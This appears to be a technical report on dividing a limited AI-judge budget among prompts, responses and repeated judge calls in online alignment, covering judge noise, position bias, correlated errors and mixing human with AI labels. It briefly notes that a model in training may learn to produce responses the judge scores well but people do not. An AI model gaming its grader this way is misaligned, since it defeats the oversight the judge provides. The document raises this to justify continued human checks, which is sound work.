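# Dividing a limited AI-annotator budget among prompts and responses in online alignment

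## How online alignment uses an AI annotator, and what the budget buys

Alignment training adjusts a language model so that its answers meet an intended standard, such as being helpful, honest and harmless. In online alignment, the model answers prompts during training, a rater scores or compares those answers, and the ratings determine how the model's parameters change. The rater can be a person, but people are slow and expensive, so developers often use another AI model instead. This can be a language model following written instructions or a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. The AI rater is called the judge here (papers also call it an annotator or grader), and one query to it is a judge call. A response is an answer sampled from the model in training, which papers on reinforcement learning call a rollout.

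Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback already worked online, with a reward model rating the current model's responses. A simpler family of methods skips the reward model and learns directly from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. These methods were usually offline, training on a fixed set of pairs that had been collected and labelled once, often from a different model. Because the model changes during training, the labels end up describing responses it no longer gives. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an online version, called online AI feedback, in which a language model picks the better of two new responses from the current model. Human raters comparing summaries of Reddit posts preferred the online version in 64% of cases and the offline version in 8%, with the rest ties. On a harmlessness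 task the figures were 60% and 4%.

AI feedback has since become an ordinary part of training large models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document of the values Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, describes its own role in training as crucial. Fortune (2026) describes one use of the document, in which the model critiques and revises its own responses against the written principles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also mentions reinforcement learning in alignment environments, and graders that may be language models or fixed programmatic checks. Rubrics are popular elsewhere. These are lists of criteria written for one particular prompt, which a judge checks one by one.

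AI feedback costs about a tenth as much as human labour, according to an earlier finding cited in *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). But a training run uses a lot of it. Guo and colleagues saw a visible change in behaviour after about 2,000 steps, which at their batch size of 128 meant some 256,000 labelled pairs. They queried the judge twice for each pair, making about half a million calls for a small model on one task.

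### One training step

Each training step starts by drawing P prompts from a prompt set. The current model samples n responses to each prompt. The judge rates every response, perhaps m times, and the training program uses the ratings to update the model's parameters. The next step starts from the updated model.

Guo and colleagues set n to 2, and the judge picks the better response. Language models tend to favour a response for its position in the pair, so Guo and colleagues put each pair to the judge in both orders and averaged the results. The update treats the sampled responses and the judge's label as fixed data, so it doesn't require differentiating through the judge, and any model that accepts a prompt can be the judge.

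Each update changes the model, so the next step needs new responses and new judge calls to evaluate them. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the same generate, evaluate and update loop and the same need to keep regenerating responses. The budget is therefore spent on a long series of small batches of judge calls, whose verdicts quickly lose their value.

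### Two ways to turn verdicts into an update

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^+$ for the response the judge preferred and $y^-$ for the one it rejected. Let $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss for one pair is

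$$L = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\operatorname{sigmoid}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss reacts to the bracket (Guo and colleagues used 0.1). The bracket measures how much more training has raised the preferred response than the rejected one, so lowering the loss widens that gap. Online DPO uses this formula unchanged and simply draws both responses from the current model. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, file several methods under this heading, including one in which the model judges its own responses.

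DPO's preference labels record which response won but not by how much. He et al. object to this, and they compared two ways of querying the same judges: asking for a score for each response, or asking which of two responses is better. With GPT-4 as the judge, scores agreed with human preferences on 79% of harmlessness pairs, while direct comparisons agreed on 56%. On helpfulness, both methods agreed with human preferences on about 74% of pairs, so the advantage of scores depends a good deal on the task.

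Group-based reinforcement learning works from scores. The n responses to one prompt form a group with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and each response gets an advantage $A_j$, a number that records how far it did better or worse than its group. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO) this is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{s + \epsilon}$$

with $\bar r$ the group's mean reward, $s$ its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others and leaves out the division:

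$$A_j = r_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k = \frac{n}{n-1}\,(r_j - \bar r)$$

Both methods then move the parameters in the direction $\sum_j A_j \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j|x)$, averaged over prompts. Here $y_j$ is the j-th response and $\nabla_\theta$ the gradient with respect to the parameters. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely. (Implementations usually add a limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.)

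Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, it ignores how far apart the rewards are when a group has two responses with different rewards. For rewards of 0.9 and 0.2, RLOO gives advantages of +0.7 and −0.7, while GRPO gives +1 and −1. For rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, RLOO gives ±0.01, but GRPO still gives ±1, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a caveat of two-response groups.

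### Groups with equal rewards

If every response in a group gets the same reward, then $r_j = \bar r$ for every response, and every advantage is zero under both GRPO and RLOO. The group has used n responses and all its judge calls, but the reward contributes nothing to the model's update. Gholipour and colleagues call such groups degenerate; a plainer term is zero-variance groups.

How often this happens is easy to work out for a judge that only passes or fails a response. Suppose each response to a prompt passes with probability p, independently of the others. All n pass with probability $p^n$ and all n fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of a zero-variance group is

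$$p^n + (1-p)^n$$

| Pass rate p | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

For a prompt the model gets right half the time, four responses will usually include both right and wrong answers. The last row is worrying for safety because a model that behaves badly on one response in a hundred will produce eight clean responses 92% of the time, and those eight judge calls then do nothing to correct it. Doubling the group to sixteen only lowers that figure to 85%.

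A 0 to 100 scale makes exact ties rare, but often this only hides the problem, because the judge's scores are noisy.

### Judge noise and judge bias

An AI judge can give the same response different scores on repeated calls, and this variation is called judge noise. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, had Claude Opus 4.1 grade short stories out of 100 and found a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points between independent gradings. If m independent scores are averaged, the standard deviation of the average is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$, so averaging six such gradings would reduce the noise to roughly 2 points.

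Judge bias is the gap between the judge's average verdict and the standard the developers intended, and averaging more verdicts does not remove it. In one task from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the evidence could not settle the question, and an honest answer had to admit that. The judge gave the honest answer 36 out of 100 and gave 100 to a dishonest answer that followed a faulty inference in the rubric. Repeating the same query would not have corrected these scores. A different query can remove a bias. For example, having the judge read each pair in both orders cancels a preference for the first position, whereas two readings in the same order would repeat it.

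The k-th score of response j is $q_j + b_j + e_{jk}$, where $q_j$ is the score the response deserves, $b_j$ is the judge's bias on that response, and $e_{jk}$ is noise that averages to zero. If $b_j$ is the same for every response in a group, subtracting the group mean cancels it. Biases that favour one response over another do harm, because training then pushes towards whatever the judge overrates.

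GRPO's division also makes judge noise more harmful. Suppose a noisy judge scores eight equally good responses between 70 and 78. These responses should produce no update, but GRPO divides the random differences by their own standard deviation and produces advantages of ordinary size. Extra judge calls don't help with this group, because they shrink the differences and the standard deviation together. They do help RLOO, which skips the division, so its spurious advantages shrink as m grows. DPO on two equally good responses trains on a random preference label, which does no systematic harm but adds variance to the update.

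### The three choices and their price

A step with P prompts, n responses per prompt and m judge calls per response uses

$$B = P \times n \times m$$

judge calls. A budget of 960 covers 120 prompts with eight responses judged once each, or 40 prompts with eight responses judged three times, or 240 prompts with four responses judged once. More prompts make the update more representative of the whole prompt set. A larger group makes ties rarer and the group's average steadier, while repeated calls bring each score closer to the judge's own average verdict.

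Published settings differ widely. Ye and Benton averaged six gradings per response when an 8-billion-parameter model was the judge and three when the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5 was. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training with one prompt per step and six responses, with a separate judge call for each criterion in the rubric. These calls multiply the annotation cost much as m does, but each grades a different criterion, so they do not average away the noise on any single one.

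Whether judge calls are the scarce resource depends on the judge. Let $c_g$ be the resources needed to generate one response and $c_j$ those needed for one judge call. A step then uses $P n (c_g + m c_j)$, before the update itself. Generation is slow because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the previous ones. A reward model can read a finished response without this delay, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. According to *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026), evaluating a response with an automatic checker takes far fewer resources than passing it through the model once. Gholipour and colleagues measured generation at 49% and 58% of the time per step on two workloads, and quote other studies at 70% to over 90%. Under those conditions, $c_j$ is small, so making fewer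 judge calls saves little.

Judging takes more compute when the judge is itself a large language model, especially if it writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because then it too generates text token by token. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a method with a 117-billion-parameter judge took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, against 8.8 hours on four for standard GRPO. That is a third more time and two thirds more GPU-hours (58.5 against 35.2). In *DecomposeRL* (2026), the run with a 32-billion-parameter judge used 240 GPU-hours. Using a set of tiny judges instead reduced that to 48, plus about 24 to train them once, and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. In the heart-medicine study, judging criterion by criterion took up most of the running time.

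Judging every intermediate step of a long task also takes substantial compute. *PAIR* (2026) estimates that a small run of 500 steps needs up to 20,000 reward computations. At half a second per call, a language-model judge would use about 2.8 GPU-hours. The estimate rises to 107 GPU-hours at a larger scale.

Using a cheaper judge is thus an alternative to allocating the budget better, and sometimes the better option, so allocation matters most when only an expensive judge is good enough. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) read verdicts from the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The policy they trained on those verdicts reached a rubric score of 0.643, against 0.594 with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts and took 10.7 times as long to judge. But when Guo and colleagues replaced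 their large judge with the smallest in the same family, the trained model's win rate against offline DPO fell from 82% to 36%.

### Judge calls as simulation runs

Simulation optimization is the study of how to choose among options that can only be tested in a simulation whose output varies from run to run. For example, a planner with fifty possible factory schedules and time for a thousand runs must decide how many runs to give each schedule. The branch called ranking and selection began in the 1950s with crop and drug trials. Hong, Fan and Luo (2021), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, describe the standard problem as using a fixed number of samples to choose among k options with unknown average performance, while maximizing the probability of picking the best one. Good procedures allocate the samples in stages, using the results so far to decide each stage.

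In the terms of simulation research, a response is an option, a judge call is a simulation run, and the prompt is the context, meaning the circumstances in which one compares options. The prompt has this role because it makes no sense to rank an answer about tax law against one about chemistry.

Ranking and selection is an imperfect fit for online alignment in two ways. First, more simulation runs bring the planner's estimate closer to a schedule's true performance in the simulated world, while more judge calls bring the trainer's estimate closer to the judge's average judgment, including its bias. Second, ranking and selection aims to identify the best option, whereas GRPO and RLOO use the reward of every response in the group. Neyman allocation, an older rule from survey sampling that minimises the variance of a weighted total, is a more natural starting point for these two methods.

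Suppose item i has weight $w_i$ in the total, its repeated measurements have standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and it receives $m_i$ calls. The variance of the estimated total is $\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2/m_i$, and one more call on item i lowers it by about $w_i^2\sigma_i^2/m_i^2$. If this reduction were larger for one item than for another, moving a call from the second to the first would lower the variance. The reductions are therefore equal at the optimum, so $m_i$ is proportional to $w_i\sigma_i$.

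Suppose two equally weighted responses have scores with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, and the budget is 40 judge calls. Uniform allocation gives each response 20 calls, for a summed variance of 0.01/20 + 0.09/20 = 0.005. Neyman allocation gives them 10 and 30, which lowers the sum to 0.01/10 + 0.09/30 = 0.004. Uniform allocation would need 50 calls to match that. Optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA), a rule for finding the best option, also accounts for how close each option is to the best one.

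Saving one call in five is useful but modest, and it depends on knowing the standard deviations. In practice they come from a pilot, a small first round of calls, and the pilot's estimates can be wrong. If the estimates were swapped, so that the steady response got 30 calls and the noisy one got 10, the variance would be 0.0093, nearly double the variance under uniform allocation.

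## Measuring the annotator's noise and bias

Scores in online alignment vary between prompts, between responses to the same prompt, and between repeated judge calls on the same response. The overall spread of scores is little help in dividing the budget, so a pilot has to measure these three kinds of variation separately.

### Running a pilot

The trainer draws prompts at random from the training set, samples at least two responses to each from the current model, and sends every response to the judge at least twice. The calls should be separate queries that use the same instructions and settings as training. Caching must be off, because a cached second call returns a copy of the first result.

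Analysis of variance then treats the k-th score of response j to prompt i as

$$x_{ijk} = \mu + a_i + d_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_i$ is how far prompt i lies from it, $d_{ij}$ is how far the response lies from its prompt's mean, and $e_{ijk}$ is judge noise. The variances of the last three terms are the between-prompt variance, the within-prompt variance and the judge noise variance. Because only the judge supplies scores here, $d_{ij}$ mixes the response's real quality with the judge's bias on it.

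Here is an invented pilot with four prompts, two responses each and two calls per response, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Response 1, two calls | Mean | Response 2, two calls | Mean | Prompt mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84, 80 | 82 | 74, 82 | 78 | 80 |
| B | 76, 78 | 77 | 66, 60 | 63 | 70 |
| C | 58, 68 | 63 | 63, 59 | 61 | 62 |
| D | 65, 59 | 62 | 48, 52 | 50 | 56 |

The first step is to estimate the judge's noise from the repeated calls. If the two scores for a response differ by d, their sample variance is $d^2/2$. Averaging this over the eight responses gives a noise variance of 18, or a standard deviation of 4.2 points.

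The variances of the response means within the four prompts are 8, 98, 2 and 72, which average 45. Each response mean averages two calls, so call noise contributes 18/2 = 9 of this, and the within-prompt variance is 45 − 9 = 36. The four prompt means have a variance of 108. Each averages two responses, which accounts for 45/2 = 22.5 of it and leaves 85.5 as the between-prompt variance.

Prompts account for 61% of the variance of a single score, responses for 26% and judge noise for 13%. GRPO and RLOO subtract the group mean, so the prompt component drops out of their advantages. The remaining variance is 36 from responses and 18 from judge noise, so a third of the variance within a group is judge noise when the judge scores each response once. On prompt C, for example, the judge scores response 2 five points higher in the first pair of calls, but response 1 nine points higher in the second.

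A real pilot has to be larger. If the scores are roughly normal, a variance estimated with $\nu$ degrees of freedom has a relative standard error of about $\sqrt{2/\nu}$. The noise estimate above has eight degrees of freedom, so its relative standard error is 50%. Fifty prompts with four responses each and two calls per response would take 400 calls and reduce the error to 10% for judge noise and 20% for the variance of the prompt means. Sometimes the subtraction gives a negative within-prompt variance, which is usually set to zero. A negative value means the pilot data show no differences between responses beyond judge noise.

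The same approach extends to other sources of variation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating with language models, estimates how much variance comes from each condition of the rating, such as the wording of the judge's instructions. It then projects how reliable the average score would be with more wordings, judges or repeats. It also distinguishes errors that move all the scores up or down together from errors that reorder the responses, and only the latter affect training on groups.

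The share of score variance that comes from the judge depends on the material being judged. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three responses per task from each model and judged them repeatedly. Sampling a new response produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as judging again, so the evaluation budget was better spent on new responses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found more judge noise with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, where 45% of the variance in scores came from repeated calls on the same question. But the responses in that study were deliberately close in quality, so real differences between them contributed less to the variance.

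### Judges at temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same query should return the same verdict every time. A pilot that repeats identical queries at this setting will therefore measure almost no judge noise. In one such pilot, described in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge scored 20 responses twice and no score changed. The reliability coefficient was a perfect 1.000, but a judge of any quality would have gotten the same result.

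The verdict can still depend on details of the query that have nothing to do with quality, such as which response comes first. Since these details stay the same between repeats, they add bias rather than noise.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero, with caching off, across about 541,000 judgments. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but it had the largest position bias. When every pair appeared in both orders, it favored one position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would do so 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same combination to a lesser degree, and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias.

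An AI judge's verdicts also depend on wording. Yagubyan rewrote the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) kept the instructions the same and made surface changes to the text being judged, such as adding social-media fillers. A Llama judge run without sampling randomness changed about 12% of its verdicts, and a GPT judge changed about 2%.

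Temperature influences these effects less than one might expect. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a small Qwen judge's instability score on hard pairs stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Setting the temperature to zero also doesn't remove every difference between repeats. In Yagubyan's experiment, it cut the share of verdicts that went against the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan attributes the remaining differences to the provider's hardware and batching, but the main experiment also shuffled the order of the responses, so some of them may be due to position bias.

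A better pilot deliberately varies details such as the wording of the instructions and the order of the responses. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* had its judge score 210 responses under three wordings of the instructions. In simulations of a judge that was deterministic for any given wording, this design still recovered the variance due to wording and estimated reliability at 0.865 instead of 1. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) used a much larger design that crossed 40 items with 48 judge prompts, both response orders and four repeats.

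If the training budget allows four calls per response, wording the query four different ways is better than repeating it verbatim, because the effects of wording then partly average out. When the annotator compares pairs, the calls should also alternate the order of the two responses.

### How often judges contradict themselves

Published rates at which AI annotators contradict themselves range from a few percent to half. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), judges made each evaluation three times. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, the most consistent judge gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

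Yagubyan called the judge 50 times on each of 29 tasks, and on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that task. The rate was only 2.9% on 14 of the tasks but 23.6% on the other 15. One call matched the 50-call majority 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 calls to reach 95%. Most repeated calls on the easy tasks were therefore wasted, which is the argument for choosing adaptively which responses to judge again. These agreement rates use the judge's own majority as the benchmark, so they don't measure whether the verdicts were right.

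To measure order effects, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and allowed no ties. GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position both times on 24% of pairs, which means it chose a different summary each time. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

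Norman and colleagues found lower rates, with a median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. More capable judges tend to have lower rates. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured 32% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 12% to 15% for several MiniMax models. The rates on hard pairs are probably the better guide for online alignment, because two responses sampled from the same model in the same step are often close in quality.

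### Why shared errors limit repeated calls

Averaging works well when errors are independent. Suppose instead that m verdicts on a response each have error variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two of the errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

which is the variance that

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent verdicts would give. As m grows, this effective number approaches $1/\rho$ and stops there. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand verdicts are worth no more than two independent ones.

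When one judge scores a response repeatedly, the error shared across calls is the judge's bias on that response. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) has data for a rough estimate of this bias. Twelve judges each scored 977 Brazilian exam essays three times at temperature 0.7. Differences in overall severity between judges made up 16.7% of the variance, but these differences would cancel within a group. Disagreements between judges about particular essays made up another 14.3%, and variation between repeated calls only 7.8%.

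If we take the average of the twelve judges as the standard, the errors of two calls to the same judge have a correlation of 14.3/(14.3 + 7.8), or about 0.65. Any number of repeated calls to one judge is then worth at most about one and a half independent calls. The true limit is lower because this calculation leaves out errors that all twelve judges share.

Experiments consistently show that repeated votes from the same model soon stop helping much. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the small Qwen model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. A formula that accounted for correlated errors predicted the accuracy of repeated votes with a median error under one percentage point, compared with 8 to 9 points for a formula that assumed independent errors.

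*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared judges with human votes on 23 pairs of AI systems where people had a clear preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recovered that preference on 22 of the 23 pairs with 25 verdicts, sometimes with fewer votes than people needed. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to recover it on 8 pairs at every sample size tested, and GPT-6 Luna failed on 16.

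Using several different judges helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and scored them against the majority label of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

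*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer judges on pairs of responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each about 92% accurate, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled shopping data with 21 judge configurations, reports a similar loss of independence.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
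|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five open-weight | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

It's unclear whether judges from different companies share fewer errors. In *SynthAVE* the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between frontier judges from different providers (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). Mixing strong and weak judges made errors more independent, but the mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone, so accuracy can matter more than independence.

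### What human labels are needed for

Measuring a judge's bias requires human labels, and a modest number can remove the simplest kind, a tendency to score too high or too low on average. Sunkavalli's judges differed in average severity by up to 219 points out of 1,000, although their scores correlated similarly with human scores (between 0.47 and 0.56). Correcting each judge's average with ten human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167, and using a hundred essays reduced it only to 160.

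Unfortunately, GRPO and RLOO already cancel this kind of error, so the errors that remain are the ones that matter for training.

### Combining human and AI labels

*Enhancing Language Model with Both Human and Artificial Intelligence Feedback Data* (Zhang, He and colleagues, Winter Simulation Conference, 2024) treats labelling as a simulation problem. It treats expensive human labels as the output of an accurate simulation and cheap AI labels as approximations of that output. The method is offline because it works on a fixed set of response pairs.

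The target is the average DPO loss that human labels would give. Let f be the loss on a pair with the human label and g the loss on the same pair with the AI label. People label $N_0$ pairs chosen at random, and the AI judge labels those and more, $N_1$ in total. With one AI judge, the estimate of the target is

$$\hat L = \bar f_{N_0} + \alpha\left(\bar g_{N_1} - \bar g_{N_0}\right)$$

where a bar means an average over that many pairs and $\alpha$ is a coefficient to be chosen. The added term is a control variate, a quantity with a known average of zero that varies together with the estimate's error. If the human-labelled pairs happen to have unusually high losses, $\bar g_{N_0}$ will probably be too high as well, and the term pulls the estimate back down. Its average is zero however biased the judge is, so the judge's bias does not carry over into the estimate.

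Write $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ for the variances of f and g, and C for their covariance. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{N_0} + \left(\frac{1}{N_0}-\frac{1}{N_1}\right)\left(\alpha^2\sigma_1^2 - 2\alpha C\right)$$

The first term is the variance with human labels alone. The AI labels therefore help only if the last bracket is negative, which requires $0 < \alpha < 2C/\sigma_1^2$.

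Zhang and colleagues' first proposition states that any positive $\alpha$ reduces the variance when the covariance is positive, but their own variance formula contradicts this. With both variances equal to 1 and a covariance of 0.8, setting $\alpha$ to 2 makes the bracket in the formula 4 − 3.2 = +0.8, so the AI labels increase the variance. Their procedure is safer because it estimates the best value, $\alpha = C/\sigma_1^2$, from a pilot. The labels then increase the variance only if the estimate is more than twice the true value or has the wrong sign.

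In this method's pilot, people and every AI judge label a small set of pairs. The trainer updates the model on the human labels, computes the losses under the updated model, and uses those losses to estimate the variances and covariances. An optimization program then picks the sample sizes that minimise the variance within a total budget. With several AI judges, the cheaper ones in turn reduce the variance of the averages from the better ones.

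Zhang and colleagues ran only limited experiments. They trained TinyLlama, a small open model, on 1,000 human labels and between 1,500 and 2,500 labels from each AI judge. They fixed these numbers in advance, so the experiments don't test the allocation rule. They then measured how often the model agreed with human answers to 80 yes-or-no questions, averaged over five runs. Agreement was 29.4% with human labels alone, 30.7% with one AI judge added, and 31.9% with three. The standard deviations between runs were 2.4 to 2.9 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The measure itself also looks doubtful, because random guessing would have scored about 50%.

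The formula gives the coefficient and sample sizes that minimise the variance of the loss. But training follows the gradient of the loss, and the best values for the gradient may be different.

### How many AI labels per human label

With one AI judge the best split has a simple formula. Let $\rho$ now be the correlation between the human-label loss and the AI-label loss. At the best $\alpha$, the variance becomes

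$$\sigma_0^2\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{N_0} + \frac{\rho^2}{N_1}\right)$$

and the labels cost $c_{\text{human}}N_0 + c_{\text{AI}}N_1$. At the optimum an extra dollar must reduce the variance equally whether it buys human or AI labels, so

$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{c_{\text{human}}N_0^2} = \frac{\rho^2}{c_{\text{AI}}N_1^2}$$

Rearranging gives the ratio of AI to human labels:

$$\frac{N_1}{N_0} = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{human}}}{c_{\text{AI}}}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

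(The formula applies when the ratio is at least 1, since the AI judge labels every pair that people label.)

Suppose a human label costs 5 dollars, an AI label costs 1 cent, and the correlation is 0.8. The ratio of AI labels to human labels is then $\sqrt{500 \times 0.64/0.36}$, or about 30. A budget of 1,000 dollars would buy either 200 human labels alone or 189 human labels and about 5,600 AI labels. The second option has 60% less variance. Matching that with human labels alone would take nearly 500 of them.

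The benefit falls quickly with a worse judge, as the following figures for the same prices show.

| Correlation | AI labels per human label | Reduction in variance at equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 46 | 77% |

Even if AI labels were free, they could reduce the variance by at most a fraction $\rho^2$, which is 64% at a correlation of 0.8. That correlation may be optimistic. Sunkavalli's correlations are between essay scores, not losses, but if values around 0.5 are typical, the saving is closer to a fifth.

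### Where to spend human checks

Human labels are worth more on some kinds of prompts than on others. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide them among many tasks when each task has its own AI predictions. They use prediction-powered inference, a method that corrects AI predictions with a smaller set of human labels in much the same way as a control variate. For task q, let $A_q$ be the variance in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's. The best number of human labels is then proportional to

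$$\sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}}$$

where $w_q$ is the task's importance and $c_q$ the cost of a label. This is Neyman allocation with costs added. In alignment, the tasks could be classes of prompts, such as medical questions or requests for code.

A judge can have a large average error without having a large $A_q$. For example, if it scores every medical answer ten points too low, a few human labels are enough to find and correct the error. More human labels should go where the judge's errors are hard to predict.

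$A_q$ is unknown in advance, so Ye and colleagues estimate it as labels come in. Each new label goes to the task with the largest value of $w_q A_q/(c_q n_q^2)$, where $n_q$ is the number of labels the task already has. In place of $A_q$ they use an upper confidence bound, a deliberately high estimate that falls as labels accumulate. This keeps them from neglecting a task because its first few labels happened to agree with the AI. This is especially important for rare harms, where a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

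In synthetic tests, the method matched the accuracy of uniform allocation with up to 22.7% fewer human labels. On a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, it needed at most 4.5% fewer. The gain was larger in constructed cases where importance, cost and difficulty all varied between tasks, with up to 40% less error than uniform allocation. A team whose prompt classes are about equally important and hard to judge would lose little by dividing its human checks evenly among them.

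### Why human checks have to continue

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows, in a related problem, the drawback of checking a judge carefully at the start and then relying on it. An evaluation platform ranks language models by asking people to compare two at a time, and it chooses each pair based on earlier results. An AI judge supplies predictions for many more prompts. The method uses the human verdicts to correct these predictions, and gives more weight to verdicts on pairs that the platform rarely chose.

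Sargent and colleagues prove that if the probability of choosing some pair of models for human comparison shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimate of how often people prefer one model to the other can improve at the usual rate, with error proportional to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Human preferences could differ slightly from what the platform believes without changing the judge's predictions, so only new human verdicts can reveal the difference.

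Steady human sampling is unnecessary only if the judge reproduces every human verdict exactly. Even a very accurate judge fails this condition, because people disagree with each other and with themselves. A good judge does reduce how much human sampling is needed, and without steady sampling estimates may still improve, but more slowly. In synthetic experiments, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision by choosing expensive comparisons less often.

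The theorem is about ranking finished models, but training a model gives a further reason to keep checking the judge's agreement with people. A pilot measures that agreement on responses from an early version of the model, and later versions may learn to write responses on which the judge and people disagree.

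## Calculating the split between prompts, responses and repeated judge calls

A trainer can use the variances from a pilot to calculate how many prompts, responses and judge calls to use. The right split depends on the purpose of the scores. Estimating an average score requires as many prompts as possible, while a training update also requires several responses to each prompt. Calculations that turn judge noise into bias require even more samples per prompt.

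### Estimating an average score

Suppose the trainer only wants the model's average score over all prompts, for example to check its progress. Write $S_P$, $S_R$ and $S_J$ for the between-prompt, within-prompt and judge noise variances. With P prompts, n responses to each and m calls per response, the average score has variance

$$\frac{S_P}{P} + \frac{S_R}{Pn} + \frac{S_J}{Pnm}$$

because the sample contains P independent prompts, Pn responses and Pnm judge calls. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give the same formula with an extra term for differences between judges.

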